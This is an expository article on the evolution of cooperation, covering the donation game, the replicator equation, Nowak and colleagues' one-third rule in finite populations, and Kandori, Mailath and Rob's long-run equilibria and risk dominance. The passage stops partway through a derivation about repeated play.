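# How cooperation evolves in structured and heterogeneous populations: the results of Nowak and Kandori

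## Why cooperation needs an explanation, and how populations are modelled

Cooperation is behaviour in which one individual gives something up to benefit another. Biologists, economists and mathematicians who study its evolution want to know how it can spread and persist in a population whose members tend to adopt whatever behaviour benefits them most. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and his co-authors have studied this question in finite populations and on networks. The economist Michihiro Kandori and his co-authors have studied populations whose members continually make mistakes, and communities in which strangers deter one another from cheating. Both groups start from the same small games.

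The simplest of these is the donation game. Each of two players decides whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A cooperator does this and a defector does not. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1. If the other player cooperates, a cooperator gets 3 − 1 = 2 and a defector gets 3. If the other player defects, a cooperator loses 1 and a defector gets 0. Defecting yields 1 more in either case, so a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do. But if both defect, each gets 0, whereas each would get 2 if both cooperated.

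A larger benefit does not change this. Whether a player receives b depends only on the other player's decision, so defecting always yields c more than cooperating. Even when b = 300, the difference is still 1.

### Three kinds of dilemma

Four payoffs describe any game of this form. The table shows what the player choosing the row receives.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
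| Cooperate | R | S |
| Defect | T | P |

In the donation game, R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. With the numbers above, the order is T > R > P > S (3, 2, 0, −1), which defines the prisoner's dilemma. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, trace the difficulty to two separate tensions. A player does better by defecting than by cooperating when the opponent cooperates (T > R), and also when the opponent defects (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma contains both tensions, and two milder games contain one each.

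The stag hunt has only the second tension, and its payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S. Two hunters together can catch a stag, which is worth 4 to each, but one who goes after a stag alone gets 0. Hares are worth 3 to a hunter who has them to himself and 2 to each if both hunt them. Each hunter does best by hunting what the other hunts, so game theorists call this a coordination game.

The snowdrift game, in which T > R > S > P, has only the first tension. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Getting home is worth 3 to each, and clearing the drift takes work worth 1. If they share the work, each gets 2.5. If only one shovels, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 3. If neither shovels, both get 0. Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does.

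### Why cooperators vanish when everyone meets everyone

To get from two players to a population, a theory needs a rule for how strategies spread. The standard one is the replicator equation, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, place at the centre of their survey of the field. If x_i is the share of the population using strategy i, f_i the average payoff of that strategy and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population, then

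dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

A strategy grows when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. The equation assumes a population so large that chance plays no role. In its usual form it also assumes a well-mixed population, one in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. With two strategies it reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D), where x is the share of cooperators. For the donation game the rest takes two lines:

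f_C = bx − c and f_D = bx, so f_C − f_D = −c;

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x), which is negative whenever both types are present.

At c = 1, cooperators fall from 90 per cent of the population to 10 per cent in about 4.4 units of time. If b = 3, the average payoff, (b − c)x, falls from 1.8 to 0.2 over the same period. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) starts from this result: selection lowers the average payoff because it acts on differences between individuals and not on the total. A cooperator's disadvantage is larger in small populations because it cannot receive its own gift. Among N players the disadvantage is c + b/(N − 1), so with ten players and the same b and c it is 1.33, compared with 1 in a very large population.

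The term bx appears in both payoffs because cooperators and defectors receive help equally often. Cooperation can survive if something directs more of the help to cooperators. Nowak lists five mechanisms that do this: kinship, repeated meetings between the same two individuals, reputation, networks of neighbours, and competition between groups. García and Traulsen (2025) say in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that cooperation is no longer a puzzle in principle. They think the remaining questions are how the mechanisms combine and whether the models' results hold when strategies are chosen less selectively.

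The same equation gives different outcomes for the other two games. In the snowdrift example, cooperators do better than defectors when they are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles at 80 per cent cooperators. In the stag hunt example, the outcome depends on the starting point. If more than two thirds of the population hunt stag at the start, everyone ends up hunting stag. If fewer than two thirds do, everyone ends up hunting hares, even though a population of stag hunters earns twice as much.

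### Strategies that resist invasion

In the stag hunt both uniform populations are safe against a few individuals who try something else. John Maynard Smith and George Price gave biologists a precise notion of this safety in 1973. Write π(A|B) for the payoff of strategy A against strategy B. In the definition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), a strategy σ is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every other strategy μ one of two conditions holds:

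- π(σ|σ) > π(μ|σ), or
- π(σ|σ) = π(μ|σ) and π(σ|μ) > π(μ|μ).

Rare newcomers almost always meet players using the established strategy, so the first condition compares how newcomers and residents do against that strategy. If they do equally well, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with newcomers, which the second condition covers. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Not every Nash equilibrium is an ESS, because a newcomer can do just as well as the residents and spread by chance.

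In the donation game, defection is an ESS because a defector gets 0 against defectors, while a cooperator gets −1. Cooperation is not an ESS because a defector gets 3 against cooperators, while a cooperator gets 2. An ESS can persist in a population that already uses it, but the concept doesn't cover how the population came to use it.

### Repetition turns the dilemma into a coordination game

Now suppose that the same two players meet repeatedly, and that after each round another follows with probability w. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). A strategy can then respond to earlier moves. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. It became famous when it won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Its natural opponent is AllD, which defects in every round.

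Two TFT players cooperate throughout and each earn b − c per round. When TFT meets AllD, TFT loses c and AllD gains b in the first round, and after that neither gives anything. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9 (ten rounds on average), the total payoffs are as follows.

| | Against TFT | Against AllD |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 20 | −1 |
| AllD | 3 | 0 |

If the table's payoffs are labelled R, S, T and P, their order is R > T > P > S, as in a stag hunt. TFT and AllD are each the best reply to themselves. The game becomes a stag hunt when (b − c)/(1 − w) exceeds b, which simplifies to w > c/b, where w is the chance of another round. In this example, repetition makes TFT stable against AllD when w is above one third.

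Repetition does not remove the other stable outcome, however. A lone TFT player among defectors still loses 1 in every first round and never earns it back. TFT gains ground only when its share of the population is above

x* = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P) = c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)].

This share is the invasion barrier. It is one half at w = 0.5, 1/18 (between 5 and 6 per cent) at w = 0.9, and about half of one per cent at w = 0.99. Longer relationships lower the barrier but never bring it to zero. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues use an example with different payoffs, R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 in each round, and ten rounds on average. The barrier is then 1/17, close to the value above for w = 0.9.

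Cooperation cannot last in the one-shot game. In the repeated game, both cooperation and defection can last, and under the replicator equation a population's starting point determines which one it reaches. Nowak and Kandori both start with these two stable outcomes and no rule for choosing between them.

Comparing only TFT and AllD is a deliberate simplification. When two TFT players meet, one accidental defection sets off a long run of retaliation. TFT's stability also depends on which other strategies are available. A player who always cooperates does as well as TFT in a population of TFT, so TFT meets neither condition for an ESS and such players can drift in. In García and Traulsen's simulated population of 20, AllD invades once enough unconditional cooperators have accumulated.

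### What a model of a population must specify

The replicator equation leaves several modelling choices implicit. Anyone modelling a finite population has to make them explicitly, and each can be interpreted in terms of both genes and individuals who learn.

| Ingredient | For genes | For learners |
|---|---|---|
| The game and the list of strategies | Payoffs change the number of offspring; strategies are inherited traits | Payoffs are money or any other success; strategies are habits or rules of conduct |
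| Who meets whom | Territory, and how far the young move away | Friends, colleagues, trading partners |
| Update rule | The order and place of births and deaths | How a person picks someone to copy |
| Strength of selection (δ) | How much the game matters for survival beside everything else | How closely copying follows success |
| Mutation (rate ε) | Errors in copying genes | Mistakes, experiments, newcomers |

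The choice of which strategies to include in a model often affects the result, and leaving out spiteful ones decides part of it in advance. García and Traulsen compare versions of a game in which players may contribute to a common fund, refuse to contribute, or stay out, and may then pay to punish others. Cooperation does well with four strategies, where only contributors can punish and only non-contributors can be punished. It collapses when everyone may punish everyone, which makes 24 strategies. It recovers in a version with nine strategies, where those who stay out can neither punish nor be punished.

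"Who meets whom" can refer to two different networks. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that the network on which individuals play need not be the network on which they replace one another. For a learner, the first consists of the people she deals with and the second of the people she imitates.

Under a birth-death update rule, an individual is first chosen to reproduce, with better odds for higher payoffs, and its offspring replaces another individual chosen at random. Under a death-birth rule, a random individual dies first and its neighbours compete for the empty place. The death-birth rule also describes a person who reconsiders her behaviour and imitates a neighbour, favouring the successful ones. The order of birth and death hardly matters in a large well-mixed population, but on a network it can determine whether selection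 favours cooperators at all.

A third rule, pairwise comparison, shows most clearly what the strength of selection does. A player looks at one other player and copies that player's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−δΔ)),

where Δ is the other player's payoff minus her own. If the other player is ahead by 1 and δ = 10, the value that Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco, in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation under the Distributed Prisoner's Dilemma*, use for strong selection, she copies almost with certainty. At δ = 0.01 the probability is 50.25 per cent, barely different from tossing a coin. In the replicator equation, δ would change only the speed of events. In a finite population it sets the balance between payoff and luck, and luck can carry a strategy across a barrier that the deterministic equation treats as impassable.

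Many exact results in this field hold for weak selection, where δ is close to zero, because the mathematics becomes linear there. Weak selection is a reasonable description of a trait with a minor effect on survival, but less obviously of people who can see that a neighbour is doing better. García and Traulsen concede that such limits often have no direct relevance to the real world, but defend them because they allow comparisons between systems.

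The natural quantity to calculate depends on whether mutation continues. If strategies change only by copying, a finite population eventually becomes uniform and stays that way, so the quantity is the probability that a given strategy takes over. Continuing mutation prevents the population from settling permanently in any state, and the quantity is then the share of time it spends in each one.

Nowak's question concerns the first of these quantities. In 2004, Nowak and colleagues asked how reciprocal cooperators can arise if a single one among defectors always does worse. They placed one TFT player in a finite population of AllD players and compared its chance of taking over with that of a player whose strategy did not affect its fitness. The result depends on whether the invasion barrier is below one third.

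Kandori's question belongs with the second. Then at Princeton, he wrote *Learning, Mutation, and Long-Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) with George Mailath and Rafael Rob of the University of Pennsylvania. The paper models a finite number of players who tend to switch to strategies that have been doing well, but who also sometimes change strategy at random. The three economists wanted to know which stable outcomes the population still occupies a positive share of the time as the random changes become very rare, and called these outcomes long-run equilibria. The two lines of work share a condition that determines which of two strategies is more common in a well-mixed population over the long run. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal credit the economists with deriving it first.

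A year earlier, in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Kandori had asked how cooperation can be sustained in a large community whose members keep changing partners. TFT works because the victim of a defection meets the defector again. In such a community that may never happen, so someone else has to do the punishing. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise one possibility from this work, contagion, in which a single deviation sets off non-cooperative behaviour that spreads from partner to partner. The prospect of that spread deters the first deviation.

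## When selection favours a single cooperator in a finite population

In a finite population, the strategy of a single TFT player can occasionally replace AllD by luck. Nowak and colleagues calculated how often this happens and whether it happens more often than it would without selection.

### The Moran process

Their model adapts P. A. P. Moran's process from population genetics, a birth-death rule for a well-mixed population of constant size N. At any time, i individuals use strategy A and the other N − i use strategy B. A earns R against A and S against B, while B earns T against A and P against B. These payoffs are for a whole game, however many rounds it has. Each step runs as follows.

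1. Everyone plays everyone else. The average payoffs are F_i = [R(i − 1) + S(N − i)]/(N − 1) for A-players and G_i = [Ti + P(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1) for B-players.
2. Payoffs translate into fitness: f_i = 1 − δ + δF_i for A-players and g_i = 1 − δ + δG_i for B-players, where δ is the strength of selection.
3. One individual reproduces. Each individual's chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness.
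4. The offspring inherits the parent's strategy and replaces a random member of the population.

The number of A-players therefore changes by at most one per step. It rises when an A-player reproduces and a B-player dies, and falls in the opposite case. The probability of a fall divided by the probability of a rise is g_i/f_i. Without mutation, the process ends when i reaches 0 or N.

The fixation probability follows from this ratio. Let x_i be the chance that A takes over when it has i players, so that x_0 = 0 and x_N = 1. This chance must equal its own average value one step later, which means that the gain from having one more A-player, x_{i+1} − x_i, is g_i/f_i times the previous gain, x_i − x_{i−1}. The first gain is ρ itself, and all N gains add up to 1. Hence

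ρ = 1/(1 + g_1/f_1 + (g_1g_2)/(f_1f_2) + … + (g_1⋯g_{N−1})/(f_1⋯f_{N−1})).

If the two strategies have the same fitness, every ratio equals 1, so the denominator sums to N and ρ = 1/N. This also follows without the formula, because the whole population eventually descends from one of its present members, and with equal fitness each is equally likely to be that ancestor. Nowak and colleagues therefore use 1/N as the benchmark and say that selection favours A replacing B when ρ exceeds it.

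A mutant with a constant fitness advantage of 1 per cent usually disappears from a population of 100. It takes over with probability 1.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant.

TFT's advantage depends on how many players use it. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the whole-game payoffs were 20, −1, 3 and 0. In a population of one TFT player and nine AllD players, with δ = 0.01, the TFT player has a fitness of 0.980 and the defectors have 0.993. If the TFT player still produces one surviving copy, the two TFT players have 1.003 and the defectors 0.997, and the advantage grows as TFT spreads. The formula gives ρ = 11.7 per cent, above the neutral 10 per cent, although the first TFT player is the least fit individual in the population. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports a similar result, calculating that a single TFT player has a 1.3 per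 cent chance of taking over a population of 100 in which everyone else plays AllD.

### The condition under weak selection

The exact formula is hard to use because the inequality ρ > 1/N involves a polynomial of order N. It becomes simple when δ is very small. Each ratio g_i/f_i is then approximately 1 − δ(F_i − G_i), and a product of such ratios is approximately 1 minus the sum of the small terms. Adding up the products gives

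1/ρ ≈ N − δ Σ (N − i)(F_i − G_i), with i running from 1 to N − 1.

Selection favours A when the sum is positive. The payoff difference at i = 1 has a weight of N − 1 because it appears in every product after the opening 1, while the difference at i = N − 1 appears only in the last product and has a weight of 1. How A performs when rare therefore matters much more than how it performs when common. Inserting the payoffs and carrying out the sums leaves a common factor of N/6, and the condition becomes

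R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4).

In a large population the constants no longer matter, and dividing by N gives R + 2S > T + 2P.

When two strategies are each the best reply to themselves, the condition can be expressed in terms of the invasion barrier, x* = (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)]. The condition rearranges to R − T > 2(P − S), which holds exactly when x* is below one third. Under weak selection in a large population, selection therefore favours a single A-player replacing B if the barrier is below one third, a result known as the one-third rule.

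### Where the figure one third comes from

The algebra gives a threshold of one third without explaining it. In *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) found an explanation by counting whom the players meet during an invasion attempt.

They begin with a neutral mutant and ignore the steps in which an individual replaces another of its own type, since these change nothing. Each remaining step is equally likely to add or remove one A-player. Starting from a single A-player, the process visits the state with j A-players 2(N − j)/N times on average before one type takes over. In a population of ten, it makes an average of 1.8 visits to the state with one A-player, 1.0 to the state with five and 0.2 to the state with nine. Most mutant lineages die out early, so the process spends most of its time in states where A is rare.

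Ohtsuki and colleagues then count the opponents in each state and weight them by these visits. In a large population, one third of either type's opponents are A-players and two thirds are B-players. An A-player thus earns (R + 2S)/3 on average over an invasion attempt, and a B-player earns (T + 2P)/3. Weak selection hardly alters the visits, so A has the advantage when its average is higher, which is the condition derived above. Using the exact visits and opponents instead of the large-population values gives the finite-N condition.

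The one-third rule does not depend much on the details of reproduction. It also holds when the whole population reproduces at once (the Wright-Fisher process) and under pairwise comparison. On networks, it holds for some update rules after an adjustment to the payoffs. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that the rule could also save experimenters work. Measuring a fixation probability directly would mean repeating an invasion about as many times as the population has members. With the rule, an experimenter only has to compare the fitness of the two types once, in a large population where A makes up one third.

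### How many rounds TFT needs

Nowak and colleagues apply the condition to their repeated prisoner's dilemma with one-round payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 (in the order R, S, T, P). If the game lasts n rounds on average, the whole-game payoffs are R = 3n, S = n − 1, T = n + 4 and P = n. Substituting them into the finite-N condition gives

n > (6N + 3)/(2N − 4).

| Population size N | Average number of rounds must exceed |
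|---|---|
| 2 | no number is enough |
| 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 3.94 |
| 100 | 3.08 |
| Very large | 3 |

TFT is a best reply to itself when n exceeds 2. Between two and three rounds, a population of TFT players can resist AllD, but selection does not favour a single TFT player taking over from AllD. The barrier in this game is 1/(2n − 3), which falls to one third at n = 3.

The row for N = 2 shows why very small populations are bad for cooperation. One TFT player and one AllD player meet only each other, and the defector finishes 5 points ahead no matter how long the game lasts. In any small population, a player who helps another is helping a substantial share of its competitors.

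When δ is fixed, very large populations create a different difficulty. With ten rounds, the barrier is a TFT frequency of 1/17, so TFT must reach about 6 players in a population of 100 but 59 in a population of 1,000. Until then it has lower fitness than AllD and must spread by chance, which becomes very unlikely in a large population. Nowak and colleagues found that Nρ, the fixation probability relative to a neutral mutant's, first rises and then falls as N grows. Selection therefore most favours the emergence of reciprocal cooperation in populations of intermediate size.

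Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give an example in which fitness equals payoff (δ = 1) and R = 2.9, S = 1.8, T = 2.2 and P = 2, which puts the barrier at 2/9. Selection favours A replacing B only in populations of 10 to 76. In larger populations, selection opposes either strategy replacing the other, even though the barrier is well below one third.

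### Stability in a finite population

These results affect what it means for a strategy to be stable. Newcomers at a disadvantage can still take over a finite population, so Nowak and colleagues propose two requirements in place of the ESS conditions. Strategy B is evolutionarily stable in a population of size N, written ESS_N, if

- a single A-player has lower fitness than the B-players, which means S(N − 1) < T + P(N − 2); and
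- A's fixation probability is below 1/N, which under weak selection reverses the inequality derived above.

In the ten-round game, AllD meets the first requirement at every population size because selection opposes a single TFT player. If selection is weak and the population has at least four players, AllD fails the second requirement because selection favours TFT taking over. AllD is therefore an ESS but not an ESS_N in such populations.

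In large populations, every ESS_N is an ESS, apart from borderline cases, but an ESS is not always an ESS_N. In small populations, neither property implies the other. In one of the paper's examples, B earns more than A whether the opponent plays A or B, so B is the only ESS. Yet A is the only ESS_N in populations of up to 17, and B is the only ESS_N in populations of 22 or more.

Spite explains such reversals. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which both strategies earn 3 against A and 1 against B. A player who chooses B gains nothing but lowers each opponent's payoff by 2. Under the replicator equation, the two strategies are equivalent. In a finite population, nobody plays against themselves, so a B-player meets slightly more A-players than an A-player does and earns slightly more. When fitness equals payoff, B's fixation probability is 3/(2N) and A's is 1/(2N), so B's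 is three times A's at every population size.

The definition compares each fixation probability with 1/N. Comparing the two probabilities with each other is a separate test, which leads to the economists' condition of risk dominance.

### What happens when selection is not weak

The one-third rule depends on taking the limit of weak selection first and the limit of large population size second, as *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* points out. In practice, Nδ has to be much smaller than 1. For payoffs of ordinary size, a population of 10,000 would need a δ far below 1/10,000, so the game would have almost no influence on who reproduces. The same paper suggests that no similar rule may hold when the population size fluctuates.

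The result changes if δ stays fixed while N grows. Nowak and colleagues show that the fixation probability ρ then goes to zero whenever B is a strict equilibrium, meaning that B earns more against B than A does. The neutral benchmark 1/N also goes to zero, but ρ falls faster, exponentially with N. With the payoffs from Taylor and colleagues' example, a single A-player in a population of 1,000 has roughly a one in ten million chance of taking over, compared with one in a thousand for a neutral mutant.

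Ohtsuki and colleagues describe the cases in between. For selection to favour the newcomer, the barrier must be below one third when Nδ is close to zero, and this threshold falls towards zero as Nδ increases (with δ itself still small). A barrier below one third is therefore still necessary under stronger selection, but it no longer guarantees that selection favours the newcomer.

Even so, a strict equilibrium is not safe at every payoff. Nowak and colleagues also fix N, set T to zero and let R become extremely large. A single A-player then needs only one surviving copy to win, and with fitness equal to payoff its chance approaches S/(S + P), however large the population. If S = 1 and P = 2, that chance is one third. A large enough population therefore protects defectors in a given game, but cooperation can overcome that protection in any given population if it is profitable enough.

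### Adding unconditional cooperators

So far the population has contained only two strategies, without mutation, so a takeover by TFT has ended the process. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies finite populations in which mutation keeps the process going by reintroducing three strategies: AllD, TFT and AllC, which always cooperates. The model also subtracts a small amount from TFT's payoff to reflect the effort of remembering and responding. AllC therefore earns slightly more than TFT when no defectors are present, and AllD is the only strict equilibrium.

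The population cycles from unconditional defection (AllD) to tit-for-tat (TFT), then to unconditional cooperation (AllC), and back to AllD. Reciprocators displace defectors, unconditional cooperators displace reciprocators because reciprocating lowers a player's payoff, and defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators. Imhof and colleagues found that the population can still spend almost all of its time at TFT.

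A strategy that is not an equilibrium can still be the most common one, as an example with 20 players shows. Players receive the ten-round payoffs above, minus 0.5 per game for those playing TFT, and fitness equals payoff. Mutations are so rare that each newcomer either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. A neutral newcomer would take over with probability 5 per cent.

| Current population | Newcomer most likely to take over | Its chance of doing so | Share of time in this state |
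|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | TFT | 10.3% | 32% |
| TFT | AllC | 5.8% | 61% |
| AllC | AllD | 44.2% | 7% |

The population spends most time in the state that is hardest to leave. AllC has only a slight advantage over TFT, so many AllC mutants typically arise before one takes over a TFT population, whereas a single AllD mutant takes over an AllC population almost half the time. TFT is common here because AllC rarely replaces it and because it replaces AllD fairly easily.

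That second reason no longer applies in a large population. With 1,000 players and everything else unchanged, TFT's chance of replacing AllD drops to about 1 in 70,000, while AllC's chance of replacing TFT is still about 1 in 60. The population then spends more than 99 per cent of its time at AllD.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, proved a result of this kind for players who occasionally make a wrong move, first letting mutation become rare and then letting the population grow. If only AllD and TFT are present, the population ends up at TFT whenever b exceeds c. If AllC is added, it ends up at AllD. With two strategies, both takeovers are extremely unlikely in a large population, but TFT wins because AllD is even less likely to take over a TFT population than TFT is to take over an AllD population. With AllC present, the population can move easily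 from TFT to AllC and then to AllD, but it cannot return to TFT as easily.

The same paper examines win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy without this weakness. A player using it repeats her last move if it earned one of the two higher payoffs and changes it otherwise. After one accidental defection, two such players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. If a win-stay, lose-shift player accidentally defects against AllC, she keeps defecting because this earns her a higher payoff, so unconditional cooperators cannot drift into the population. The strategy's disadvantage is that it cooperates with AllD in every second round.

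For a population of 10,000 with all four strategies and c = 1, Imhof and colleagues calculated that the population spends 92 per cent of its time at AllD when b = 2, but 96.5 per cent at win-stay, lose-shift when b = 2.5 and practically all of it there when b = 3. TFT never reaches 2 per cent, but without it, win-stay, lose-shift needs a benefit of more than three times the cost under weak selection. When TFT is available to displace AllD first, that threshold falls to twice the cost.

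The outcome also depends on which strategies the model includes. When the three authors added a forgiving version of TFT that cooperates after one defection in ten, the population spent 67 per cent of the time playing it at b = 2, where it had previously spent 92 per cent playing AllD. García and Traulsen object to the three-strategy model on similar grounds. Two of its three strategies are cooperative, so under weak selection cooperators are more common partly because of the modeller's choice of strategies. In their own simulations, including every strategy that reacts to the opponent's last move reduced cooperation modestly, but reciprocity still evolved. This suggests that the bias exaggerates the original result rather than producing it.

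The last assumption is that mutation is rare. Modellers often assume this for convenience. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) notes that the explicit formula for ρ makes such simulations faster by many orders of magnitude. When mutation is more frequent, several strategies coexist, and a TFT player may find other reciprocators already in the population. The paper finds that cooperation can then reach high levels even when the benefit barely exceeds the cost.

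## Which outcome lasts when players keep changing at random

For games with two strategies, Kandori and colleagues calculated the share of time a population with continuing mutation spends in each state. They introduced the idea with a story about a dormitory.

### Ten students and two computer systems

Ten students live in a dormitory, and each uses one of two computer systems. They meet at random and can work together only if their systems match. A meeting is worth 2 to each student if both use the better system, 1 to each if both use the worse one, and 0 if their systems differ. If a share x of the dormitory uses the better system, a student gets about 2x per meeting from using it and about 1 − x from using the worse one. The better system is therefore worth more when over a third of the students use it. It spreads to everyone if at least four students use it, and dies out otherwise.

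Now and then a student changes system for reasons unrelated to these payoffs. Someone experiments, or moves out and makes room for a newcomer with a different computer. Suppose that each student changes in this way with probability 0.1 per period, and that everyone else immediately adopts whichever system pays more. When all ten use the worse system, four random changes in one period are enough to upset it. When all ten use the better system, it takes seven. The binomial distribution gives the probabilities:

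P(at least 4 of 10 change) = 0.0128;

P(at least 7 of 10 change) = 0.0000091.

Random changes take about 78 periods on average to move the students from the worse system to the better one, and about 100,000 to move them back. In the long run, the better system is therefore ahead in about 99.9 per cent of periods, whichever system the students started with.

When players change less often, both outcomes last longer and the difference between them grows. At a change rate of 0.01, the worse outcome lasts about 500,000 periods on average and the better one about 860 billion.

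The model behind this example makes three assumptions. The first is inertia, meaning that only some players reconsider their strategy in any period. The second is that those players are short-sighted. They choose the strategy that does best against the current population, without trying to forecast what others will do. Inertia makes this more reasonable, because a strategy that does well today will usually still do well next week if few people have changed in the meantime. The calculation above leaves out inertia for simplicity. Including it would change the waiting times, but the relevant numbers would still be four and seven.

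The third premise is that random changes are independent, which makes seven changes much less likely than four. If a single event, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a fault shared by copies of one program, changed many players at once, the number of players who must change would be a poor guide to how unlikely an upset is.

### The limit distribution and how to find it

Let the state z be the number of players using the first strategy, from 0 to N, and let P(ε) be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another in one period at mutation rate ε. When ε is positive, the population can eventually get from any state to any other. It then has exactly one stationary distribution μ(ε), which solves

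μ(ε) = μ(ε)P(ε).

The entries of μ(ε) are the shares of time that the population spends in each state in the long run, and they do not depend on the starting point. The limit distribution is μ* = lim μ(ε) as ε goes to zero, and a long-run equilibrium is a state with a positive share in μ*.

A very small mutation rate leads to different outcomes than a rate of zero. Without mutation, a dormitory that starts with the worse system keeps it forever. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, credits Dean Foster and Peyton Young with introducing the study of the limit as mutation becomes rare to evolutionary game theory in 1990, under the name stochastic stability. In Young's 1993 model, players respond to a sample of past play, and the model selects the same equilibrium in two-strategy coordination games.

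Solving for μ(ε) directly is often impractical. Kandori and colleagues used a shortcut from the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, which replaces the equations with a count of mutations. Pick a target state z. A z-tree is a diagram with exactly one arrow leaving every other state, drawn so that following the arrows from any state leads to z. Multiply the transition probabilities along the arrows of each z-tree, and let q_z be the sum of these products over all z-trees. The share of time spent in z is then

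μ_z(ε) = q_z / (q_0 + q_1 + … + q_N).

An arrow's probability stays positive as ε shrinks if ordinary adjustment can follow the arrow, and is of order ε^m if the arrow needs m mutations. Multiplying the probabilities of all the arrows in a tree gives a product of order ε raised to the total number of mutations in the tree. As ε goes to zero, the trees with the fewest mutations outweigh all others, so the long-run equilibria are the states that have those trees.

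In the dormitory, the tree for universal use of the better system requires four mutations. States with four to nine users of that system reach universal use by adjustment alone. States with one to three users drift down to zero, from which an arrow requiring four mutations leads back above the threshold. The tree for universal use of the worse system requires seven mutations because it needs an arrow out of the better outcome. The tree for a mixed state needs arrows out of both uniform states, which together require at least five mutations. The better outcome therefore has the tree with the fewest mutations, and the time spent at the worse outcome relative to the better one shrinks in proportion to ε³.

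### Risk dominance

The same count works for any two-strategy game in which each strategy is the best reply to itself (R > T and P > S). The first strategy pays more when its share exceeds the invasion barrier, x* = (P − S)/(R − T + P − S). The set of states from which adjustment leads to a given outcome is that outcome's basin of attraction. Leaving universal use of the second strategy takes about x*N mutations, and leaving universal use of the first takes about (1 − x*)N. The outcome with the larger basin is harder to leave, so it is the long-run equilibrium. The first strategy has the larger basin when x* is below one half, which means

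R − T > P − S, or R + S > T + P.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already named this property risk dominance. A player who thinks her partner is equally likely to choose either strategy expects (R + S)/2 from the first and (T + P)/2 from the second, and the risk-dominant strategy is the one with the higher expected payoff. In small populations, the condition for the first strategy to be risk-dominant becomes R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2) because nobody plays against herself. This approaches R + S > T + P as N grows.

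The better system in the dormitory is risk-dominant, since 2 + 0 exceeds 0 + 1. But a risk-dominant outcome can also be the one with lower payoffs. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) uses the following game, where each entry is the row player's payoff.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 4 | 6 |

Everyone would be better off if all played strategy 1, which would give each player 8 instead of 6. However, strategy 1 gives the higher payoff only when more than 60 per cent of the population uses it. In a population of 100, it takes 40 mutations to upset the better outcome and 61 to upset the poorer one, so the long-run equilibrium is the one that gives each player 6. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, the poorer outcome is also the long-run equilibrium, and everyone hunts hares.

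Kandori and colleagues found that this conflict cannot arise when the two strategies have the same worst possible payoff. The long-run equilibrium is then also the outcome that is better for everyone. The two computer systems meet this condition, since each has a worst payoff of 0. In Bergin and Lipman's game the worst payoffs differ, since strategy 1 can leave a player with 0 while strategy 2 guarantees at least 4.

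Whether the safer strategy is selected also depends on how players learn. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, reports a result by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo for players who meet random partners and imitate whatever has earned the most. Suppose everyone plays strategy 2, and then two mutants switch to strategy 1. If they happen to meet each other, they earn 8 while everyone else earns 6, and the others copy them. Two mutations can therefore be enough to move a population of any size to strategy 1, and the better outcome prevails. A player who calculates a best reply would instead keep playing strategy 2, because nearly all her future partners still play it.

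### Where defection is dominant

Risk dominance applies only when a game has two stable outcomes. Kandori and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers games in which one strategy is the better reply whatever the opponent does, as defection is in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The long-run equilibrium of that dilemma is universal defection. The tree for that state contains no mutations, because short-sighted adjustment leads to it from every other state. Even if every player accidentally switched to cooperation at once, each would do better by defecting in the next period.

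When cooperation is not stable, mutation produces only a few cooperators. In the donation game, if every player adjusts in every period and errs with probability 0.01, an average of 1 per cent of players cooperate, whether the benefit is 3 or 300. Random change can help cooperation prevail only if something else has first made it stable.

Repetition can do this. In the repeated donation game with only TFT and AllD, the invasion barrier is below one half when

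w > 2c/(b + c).

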